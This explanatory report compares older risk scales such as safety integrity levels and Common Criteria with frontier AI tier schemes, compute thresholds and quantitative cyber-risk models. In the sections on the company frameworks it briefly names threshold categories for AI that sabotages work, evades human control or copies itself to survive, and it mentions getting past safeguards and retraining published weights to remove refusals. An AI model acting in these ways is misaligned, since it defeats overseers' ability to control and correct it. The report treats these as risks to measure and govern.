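The US government gave the scheme much of its authority. From July 2002, it required national security systems, which handle classified information or intelligence work, to use evaluated products. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, counted about 20 products with US evaluations in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, with another 142 waiting. The requirement probably caused much of that growth.

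Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported critics' complaint that at EAL 1 to 4, which covered most products, evaluators examined the development process and its documents instead of the software. US officials were more positive, telling GAO that evaluations found flaws in nearly every product and led to two or three fixes on average. But a company could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation and still get a certificate for the rest. The officials had never collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements, so GAO concluded that nobody had measured whether the programme worked.

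From May 2000, governments in a mutual recognition arrangement accepted each other's certificates up to EAL 4, which saved companies from paying for a new evaluation in every country. The members narrowed the arrangement in September 2014. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, they now recognise evaluations only up to EAL 2, unless the product meets a collaborative protection profile. Governments, companies and laboratories write these profiles together, and each profile sets security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls.

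According to CCRA's *Vision Statement*, the members wanted comparable, reproducible results at a reasonable cost, and recognition at a level that all of them could achieve. Every member supported the new profiles, but CCRA (2012) recorded that two objected to the EAL 2 limit. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post from the testing laboratory atsec, inferred that some countries no longer trusted other countries' certificates at the old levels, and warned that an evaluation reduced to a checklist would be worthless. The American scheme preferred profiles for practical reasons, and NIAP (2023) advertises them to companies as faster, cheaper and more predictable.

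*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) later used software to match products covered by more than 5,000 Common Criteria certificates to known vulnerabilities. Products with higher assurance levels did not have clearly fewer vulnerabilities (correlation −0.02), but their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe (−0.28). This is modest evidence for the scheme, but it does not prove that the stricter checks caused the difference, and severity was itself measured by CVSS scores. The analysis also excluded smart cards, whose makers rarely report weaknesses to the public database.

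About 41% of the matched vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of those matches may be wrong, since the matching software was right about 89% of the time. But the researchers also found that one manufacturer took three years after certification to fix three weaknesses that were already public when its product was certified.

The arrangement has kept growing and had 36 participants in August 2025 (Common Criteria, *News and Events*, 2025). Recent members have mostly joined to accept certificates rather than issue them. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019 because it thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security.

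### The five scales compared

| Scale | What a level describes | Repeatability | Who checks | Who recognises it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity levels | How reliably a safety system works | Good for hardware failure rates, weaker where engineers choose the target by points | Supplier and operator, often with an outside assessor | Equipment buyers and other industry standards | Formal revision by the IEC |
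| Biosafety levels | How a laboratory contains microbes | Detailed criteria, but local judgement about which level to use | Mostly the institution's own committee | Research funders and laboratories | New editions of the manuals |
| INES | How serious a nuclear event was | Early ratings can move by several levels | Officials in the affected country | Governments and the media | New editions of the manual |
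| CVSS | How severe a software weakness is | Poor on several questions | Often only the scorer's colleagues | Payment-card industry, software companies and their customers | New versions from FIRST |
| Common Criteria | How thoroughly a laboratory checked a product | Doubts about it led members to narrow recognition | Accredited laboratory, then a national body | Governments in the arrangement | New releases and product profiles; listed certificates last five years |

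### What came before authority, and what came after

All five scales had authors whom people in the field already took seriously, and all five helped with a decision that somebody had to make anyway, such as which valve to order for a plant or which security weakness to fix first. Formal status mattered less. CVSS and the American biosafety manual are not formal international standards, but they became as familiar in their fields as IEC 61508 and Common Criteria, which are.

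Buyers and funders also applied pressure early. The American purchasing rule took effect when very few products had a US evaluation, and NIH's funding condition predates the biosafety manual. INES is the exception, since governments adopted it when little beyond public understanding was at stake.

Evidence that the scales worked usually came long after they had become authoritative. GAO found no measure of Common Criteria's effectiveness almost four years after the purchasing rule took effect, and Janovsky and colleagues published their analysis 17 years after that. Businesses were already failing payment-card scans over CVSS scores when Wunder and colleagues showed how much those scores depend on who assigns them. Safety integrity levels are an exception, at least for hardware, because engineers had long kept records of how often parts fail.

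Repeatability was also mostly added later. The Common Criteria countries recognised certificates up to EAL 4 for 14 years before they required shared profiles for recognition above EAL 2. By then companies had built their products and paperwork around the old levels, which may be one reason two members resisted the change. A group that wants an AI tier standard to gain influence quickly could probably also seek adoption first and evidence later, but it would have to persuade companies to accept different tiers once the evidence arrived.

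### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some proposals for US law would copy nuclear or biosafety levels for AI, and the research organisation RAND has proposed security levels for protecting AI models. The older scales had advantages that AI lacks, though not every scale had the same advantages.

Biologists usually know which microbe they are handling and how it spreads. If they find a new one, they can often start from what they know about its relatives. AI companies can also start from earlier models, but a new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, and testers may not think to look for them. A biosafety committee would be in a similar position if it had to choose a containment level before anyone had identified the microbe.

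An even bigger difference is in the failure data available. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 identical safety devices running all year, for a total of 8.76 million hours. At the upper limit for SIL 3, one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, it should expect about 0.9 failures a year. It can learn whether the devices meet the target by watching many of them for several years. This works because the devices wear out more or less independently. A million copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that gets past the safeguards of one copy will probably work on the others. These weaknesses resemble software faults, which IEC 61508 doesn't assign a probability. An AI tier standard could borrow the tenfold steps between SILs, but there wouldn't be the same evidence for its numbers.

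INES also benefits from facts that can eventually be measured, such as how much radioactive material escaped. But officials assign its levels after an accident, while an AI company has to choose a tier before release, so INES may be a better template for reporting AI incidents than for deciding which models are safe to release.

CVSS and Common Criteria are closer to AI because both deal with software and with attackers who adapt. They also became influential without good failure data, so an AI tier standard could gain authority without it too. Their record on accuracy is less encouraging. One scorer worked backwards from a preferred result despite having little to gain, and an AI company would have more reason to do so, because it might save months of work by keeping its model out of a higher tier.

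Either kind of scheme would be hard to apply well to a field that changes as fast as AI. A Common Criteria evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the certificate covers one fixed configuration. In GAO's survey, 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the listed versions were out of date. An AI company may change its model or release a successor before such a long evaluation ends. A CVSS assessment typically takes about five minutes, which is fast enough to keep up but too short to run an uplift study or test a model's safeguards.

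## Which tier schemes for advanced AI exist, and why is none the reference?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, modelled its tiers loosely on biosafety levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own tiers, the EU began to expect companies to have them, and researchers in China proposed another scheme. The schemes differ on which abilities count as dangerous, what to compare them with and what a company must do next, and the companies keep rewriting theirs.

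### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic called its original tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level paired a set of abilities with the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

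Anthropic then loosened the scheme in stages. In October 2024 it redefined "ASL" to refer only to a set of safeguards, not to models. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer that the 2023 policy had required between the scale of a tested model and the scale at which a model might cross a threshold, because nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. In March 2025 it also stopped promising to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. Its explanation, that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", is a problem for anyone who wants to standardise tiers.

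The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The rewritten policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet those recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. It would still delay a highly capable model in some situations, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

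Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version in less than five months. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks.

The research threshold shows how hard it can be to define a boundary. A company can cross it if AI makes overall progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Because gains multiply, a year that would normally bring 9-fold progress would instead bring roughly 81-fold. Anthropic reworded the definition in April and again in July, when it added that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. It conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

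On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it told US financial regulators that the company had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first judgement is about a model and the second is about the company. But if a company can meet the threshold while its newest model does not, the threshold no longer sorts models into tiers.

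Anthropic also keeps the right to pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has stayed closer to fixed tiers. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

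Astra was the first model to reach Critical, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to that threshold. Experience with a real model may be a good reason to revise the rules, but a company also has the most to gain from softer rules when its model is close to a threshold. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the same test results would not have crossed one.

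On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It has three numbered tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. The upper two biological tiers use the same descriptions as High and Critical.

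The two documents set different thresholds for harm. The legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI acknowledges that its definitions may differ, because the legal framework follows the law and the Preparedness Framework follows OpenAI's own priorities. Readers therefore have to know which document a tier comes from, even within one company.

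### Google DeepMind, the EU and China

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers misuse, the automation of AI research and models that might evade human control. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the level if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm at a severe scale. The company measures this in "reference scenarios", set descriptions of how an attack might unfold. This definition is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's.

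Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they should define tiers for the four kinds of risk in OpenAI's legal framework. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what models can do, though companies may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current position, so that the scale doesn't run out of levels as the nuclear event scale did at Chernobyl. Companies must also justify their tiers and allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

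But the Code, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets companies set the tier boundaries. It is therefore a standard for writing tier schemes and would need much more detail to be a tier scheme itself.

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the first version of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Its yellow line gives early warning, and its red line marks intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. Above the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both. Assessors consider what the model can do, where people will use it and who might misuse it.

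The two organisations tested a range of models in the same year and found none above a red line. For biological and chemical risks, they could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. The colours make the consequences easy to understand, but a developer still has to decide what evidence is enough to put a model in a zone.

### One biological test, several answers

The differences are easiest to see on a single hazard. The table compares what each scheme requires for biological misuse.

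| Scheme | What puts a model in the tier | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | No year given | Keep current safeguards or better ones |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team no longer needs one of the world's few leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats |
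| OpenAI, High or Tier 2 | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical or Tier 3 | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or AI can complete the whole process alone | No year given | Adequate safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Additional expected harm at a severe scale | Set attack scenarios | A reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable before general release |
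| EU Code | Whatever measurable boundary the company sets and justifies | The company's choice | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Shanghai and Concordia | Crossing a yellow or red line | Depends on the setting and the likely attacker | Controlled release at yellow, suspension at red |

The three American companies' thresholds describe a model without its safeguards. Each company considers safeguards later, when it decides whether the residual risk is low enough for release. A model can therefore stay at High permanently and still be sold to the public.

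The choice of baseline can affect a model's tier as much as the model itself does. Suppose testers give the same harmless laboratory task to four groups of novices, with these invented results: 5% succeed with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best AI of 2023, 30% with a rival company's current model and 33% with the new one. The success rate with the new model is more than six times the 2021 rate, about double the 2023 rate and only three percentage points above the rate with the rival's model. OpenAI would have good reason to call the model High, while a company that counted only what its model added to those already on sale could report almost no uplift.

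A fixed baseline year keeps standards from slipping, as they would if every company compared its model with the last release. But that baseline gets harder to use over time. Testers can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021, from before ChatGPT existed, or find novices who have learned nothing from AI since. They would have to rely on old studies or on estimates of how people would have done in 2021.

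Anthropic allows comparisons with rivals, but it must also report the absolute level of risk from its own models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

Different schemes also draw the line at different stages of an attack. Suppose a model can help a trained microbiologist design a dangerous new pathogen, but not produce or spread it. OpenAI's assessors could reasonably decide that the model had reached Critical because it had enabled an expert to develop a new threat. OpenAI would then have to apply stronger safeguards while developing the model. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers the whole path from design to dissemination, so its assessors could decide that the same model had not reached it. Anthropic's existing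 protections would then be enough under its policy.

The schemes can also differ in the scale of harm they cover. For new weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model that helped someone kill a hundred people with a known poison would be far below that level, but might still fall under OpenAI's legal framework.

Even when two companies agree that a model has crossed a threshold, they may have committed to different safeguards. If a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, the company plans to apply its current kind of protections to more uses. It recommends much stricter safeguards for the industry, which would probably require security at about level 4 of RAND's five proposed levels. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the world's most capable state hackers, and Anthropic does not promise to reach it on its own. A regulator who copied Anthropic's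 threshold would still have to choose between the two sets of safeguards.

### What formal standards would add

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. It also draws on Guide 51 and on ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices.

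They found that companies often leave out things that a risk manager in another industry would expect. Many frameworks do not define risk, justify their thresholds, or show how a test result translates into a likelihood and severity of harm. Most do not make clear whether the people responsible for safety will have enough staff and money. The standards also distinguish between the managers who handle a risk and the people who oversee those managers, and company frameworks do this unevenly.

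The standards, by contrast, describe only in general terms how an organisation should set its criteria, so a company could follow them without learning when a model becomes dangerous in biology. They also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC's reviews can be 3 to 12 years apart. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 also mostly leave out useful practices that the frameworks include, such as testing by outsiders and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

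Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. A future standard would require companies to justify each threshold, connect it to likelihood and severity, and keep the levels consistent so that people can compare them. Companies would also have to decide in advance what a bad result could lead to, such as stronger safeguards or a cancelled release. These requirements are sensible, but they would not by themselves produce a common tier, because two companies could each carefully justify a different threshold, as the EU Code already allows.

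Some of the gaps have since narrowed. OpenAI's legal framework defines the risks it covers, and the company now estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four categories. It also refers to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and to NIST's risk guidance. But the published tiers still describe abilities, and OpenAI does not give a probability of harm for any of them.

### How complete are the company frameworks?

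*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks to measure how far companies fall short of good practice. It uses 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement.

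The criteria cover four areas. A company should look for risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It should state how much risk it will accept and choose indicators that show when it is nearing that limit. It should have safeguards ready for each threshold, and it should make clear who decides and who checks the decision. The indicators should come in pairs. If a model reaches a certain score on a biology test, for example, its safeguards must resist a certain level of attack, and the company should be able to show why that keeps the risk acceptable.

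Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The ceiling is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, the area that matters most for tiers. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell whether a model had exceeded the company's limit. The ceiling is much higher for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow practices from other industries, but most had borrowed little, and seven of the twelve scored zero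 on internal audit.

These scores are based on written commitments, so a company with good practices but a thin document would score badly, while one that broke its promises could score well. The researchers mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The criteria also build on an earlier risk management framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos helped write the study. Someone who thinks practices from aviation suit AI poorly might score the same documents differently.

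Anthropic's 34% is also for a policy it has since rewritten. The new policy has more reporting and outside review but weaker commitments to stop, so its score is hard to guess. Stelling and colleagues noticed that some other companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Anthropic at least publishes a list of its changes, so outsiders can see what it has given up.

### Training compute as a legal boundary

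Lawmakers in the EU and California could not wait for agreement on dangerous abilities, so they used training compute, which is easier to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations.

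These numbers determine which models the rules cover, but they don't measure how dangerous each model is. In Europe, a company whose model is above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, though it can argue that the model doesn't pose any. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In California, developers must publish information about each new frontier model, and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

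Engineers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European line and below the Californian one. A biology test can't be run until the model exists, and a company could manipulate it more easily than this estimate.

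However, better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three. It would then be below both thresholds, while being just as capable.

The duties that California's law sets for new frontier models don't apply to a model that stays below 10^26 operations, however capable it is. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about an OpenAI proposal to limit models by another technical measure.

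Some leading models may still be large enough to be covered, because the disclosure is only about "most" models. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's biggest models may well be among these larger ones. A company that has trained one such model still has to publish its framework. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of the Claude range, but many of those models used far less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article.

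OpenAI's proposal has a similar problem. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But a second stage, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, can add much ability without changing that number. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The later o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

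Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors inside companies. Compute could still be a useful first filter, as long as lawmakers lower the threshold when methods improve or have another way to include capable models below it. But it would be a poor boundary between tiers, because two models with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

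### The case for letting schemes differ

One reasonable argument against adopting a single scheme now is that companies are still finding out which thresholds make sense, and can learn more by trying several. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a point for further checks. If an international committee had adopted the 2023 policy as a standard, companies might still be using the original threshold.

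No company scored above 34%, but the practices found across all of them would together score 54%. A standard based on any one company's framework would have missed many of those practices.

An experiment also needs comparable results, however, and the current variety of schemes is much worse at producing them. Companies change their thresholds, tests and safeguards at the same time, sometimes without explaining why. They also use different baselines and publish different amounts of evidence. If two companies reach different conclusions about biological risk, an outsider often can't tell whether their models differ or only their methods.

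Companies could keep some of the benefits of variety without these problems by agreeing on what to report before they agree on thresholds. If OpenAI and Anthropic each published how novices performed on the same task with its new model, with the tools of 2021 and with the best AI of 2023, outsiders could apply either company's threshold to both models without either company having to change its tiers first.

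## Should tiers measure capability, scenarios or expected harm?

Even if companies shared their test results, a common standard would still have to specify what its tiers measure. A tier can describe what a model can do, an event the model might help cause, or how much harm the model is expected to cause. The table uses invented thresholds to show how a high tier for cyberattacks might read in each case.

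| Basis | A model is in the high tier if | What assessors have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | it can break into a simulated company network without human help | How the model performs in a test |
| Scenario | criminals could plausibly use it to shut down a city's hospitals | Whether each step of the story is realistic |
| Expected harm | it would add more than $100 million a year to the damage from cyberattacks | Who would attack, how often, with what success and at what cost |

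In a June 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's expert meeting, Caputo and colleagues prefer tiers based on expected harm, then scenarios, then capability. Most companies start from capability. Caputo and colleagues recommend estimating harm numerically where possible, and suggest starting with cyberattacks because cybersecurity already has mature methods for managing risk. Where estimates would be impossible or too uncertain to be useful, assessors would choose a set of representative scenarios. The top tier would be the full scenario coming true, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it, such as one hospital losing its appointment system for a day. Assessors would use capability tiers for risks that fit neither approach.

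The main reason for this order is that a model can have a dangerous ability without causing harm. If a company knows only that its model can write malicious software, it can't tell how much danger the model adds or how much of it a safeguard removes. Estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be would let the company work out both amounts.

Whatever the tiers measure, companies have to reassess a model throughout its life. Forecasts before training are harder to make for specialised biology models and for models that reason at length before they answer. After release, someone may find a technique that makes many old models more capable at once. The memo suggests grouping similar models and retesting one from each group, if researchers can show that models in a group respond alike.

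### How a risk model works

A quantitative risk model traces the path from a hazard to the harm it could cause. Suppose the hazard is a new AI model's skill at breaking into computer networks. Criminals have to get access to the model and use it in an attack. Some attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims money. The expected harm in a year is the number of attempts that year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average damage from a success.

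In a hypothetical case, criminals try 200 times a year to lock large companies out of their own data and demand a ransom. Without AI, they have a 20% chance of getting into the network, then a 25% chance of taking over its main servers, then a 20% chance of encrypting the data before anyone stops them. Each attempt therefore has a 1% chance of success (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2), which means two successes a year on average. If each success does $50 million of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year.

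The new model triples the chance of getting in, to 60%, and doesn't help with the other steps. The overall chance of success rises to 3% and the expected harm to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million a year. If the high tier starts at $100 million of added harm, the model belongs in that tier.

The company then introduces a safeguard that stops 80% of the extra successes, reducing them from four a year to an average of 0.8. The added harm falls to $40 million, which puts the model below the threshold. The next table changes one input at a time.

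| Change | Added harm without the safeguard | Added harm with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $40 million |
| The model raises the success rate only to 1.5% | $50 million | $10 million |
| The model also triples the number of attempts, to 600 | $800 million | $160 million |
| Each success costs $150 million | $600 million | $120 million |
| The safeguard stops only 40% of the added successes | $200 million | $120 million |

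Each of the last three changes puts the safeguarded model back in the high tier. Testers can study the success rate and the safeguard before release, but the number of attempts and the damage depend on criminals and their victims. A company could get a lower tier by choosing optimistic values for the inputs that outsiders find hardest to check.

A risk model can be useful before anyone trusts its totals, because it shows where help from AI would matter. Even if the AI model got criminals into every network, only 5% of their attempts would succeed, because the other two steps would stop the rest. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives a similar example, in which modellers might find that moving through a victim's systems is the main bottleneck for attackers without AI, so testers would know to watch that ability.

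Modellers can miscalculate expected harm if they lump different attackers together. Suppose that amateurs make half of the 200 attempts, succeed 1% of the time and cause $10 million of damage per success, while professionals make the other half, succeed 5% of the time and cause $90 million per success. Averaging the two groups' figures gives a 3% success rate and $50 million of damage per success, so expected harm is $300 million, as before. But the amateurs cause $10 million of expected harm and the professionals $450 million, for a total of $460 million. Averaging misses about a third of the harm because the attackers who succeed more often also do more damage per success.

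Assessors also have to agree on what counts as one event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can look improbable per interaction with an AI system but very probable per year. In the ransomware case, a single AI-assisted attempt has a 3% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 99.8%. A threshold of "unlikely" could therefore admit or exclude the same model, depending on whether an assessor considers the probability per interaction or per year.

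### Tying safeguards to tiers

Caputo and colleagues say a company has a risk budget when it may choose its own safeguards. Outside auditors or a written safety argument would show that the remaining expected harm is within the limit. In the memo's example, a new refusal technique costs $500,000 and makes attempts to get dangerous help 10% less successful. The company could compare that cost with the price of other safeguards and buy the cheapest combination that keeps expected harm within the limit.

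The effect of combined safeguards is easy to overestimate. In the ransomware case, the company has to remove at least half of the $200 million of added harm. Suppose refusals alone would stop 30% of the added successes and monitoring alone would stop 50%. If the two fail independently, together they stop 65%, which leaves $70 million. But if monitoring already catches everyone the refusals would have stopped, the refusals add nothing and $100 million remains. This overlap is quite likely, because criminals who can evade monitoring are probably good at getting past refusals too.

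If a regulator instead fixes the safeguards for each tier, nobody has to estimate how much each safeguard helps. The memo's main candidate for such a rule is protecting a model's weights from theft, regardless of cost. But the regulator has to know which safeguards work and keep the list of required ones up to date.

Neither approach helps if attackers can remove the safeguards. Once a company publishes a model's weights, for example, anyone can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. According to the memo, some very capable models may then be unacceptable whatever their benefits, and companies should not release them until they have safeguards that last.

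Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to turn a risk limit into targets that engineers can test. It uses the paired indicators, one for the danger and one for the safeguards, that Stelling and colleagues later looked for in company frameworks. For a given limit, each level of danger has a minimum level of protection. With the ransomware figures and a limit of $100 million of added harm, the pairs would be:

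| Success rate with the model | Added harm without safeguards | Share of added successes the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $200 million | 50% |
| 6% | $500 million | 80% |
| 11% | $1 billion | 90% |

Any two of the three quantities (the limit, the danger and the protection) determine the third. If a company can't reach the required level of protection, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development until it can. They also want companies to pair each level of danger with the protection it requires before the final training run. After training, a company would only have to measure the model and look for unforeseen dangers, so the method need not cause long delays.

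This arrangement keeps the flexibility of a risk budget while giving auditors something definite to check. Its reliability still depends on the risk model that connects the two indicators. If the real number of attempts is three times the assumed number, a company could meet every target on the list and still exceed the limit.

### Attempts to model real systems

Several companies have put numbers in their cyber thresholds, but these aren't estimates of risk because they don't include the likelihood of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects some examples. Two of them describe a capability: the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, and Meta referred to weaknesses that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. A third describes severity, with xAI defining catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1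 billion of damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed public attempt to fill that gap. It presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a government agency sabotaging the power grid. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 types of tactic.

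They first used crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. Then, to work out what a model's test score implies about crime, they used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software weaknesses for which companies had paid rewards.

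For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each of ten factors would change if criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert did this for five levels of difficulty, giving a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their differences in a workshop and revised their estimates. A computer repeatedly drew random values from their ranges and multiplied them together to produce a spread of possible totals. Making the estimates and discussing them took so much of the experts' time that, for the other eight attacks, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts instead.

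In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for fraud by amateurs, whom AI could help to write convincing personal emails. In the other two cases, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts thought clumsy AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But at least part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

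In the ransomware case, the risk estimate depended heavily on whom the researchers asked. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts estimated a much larger rise in total risk, in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. That difference could move a risk by a whole tier on a scale with tenfold steps, such as the safety integrity levels.

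Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers could get past any safeguards and that defenders would not respond with AI. They also relied on the Cybench benchmark, which is now too easy. A leading model solved 55% of it in late 2025, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark because it could no longer separate new models. Once AI can solve every task in a benchmark, a risk model that depends on it can't measure further progress, so its maintainers have to find a harder test and question the experts again.

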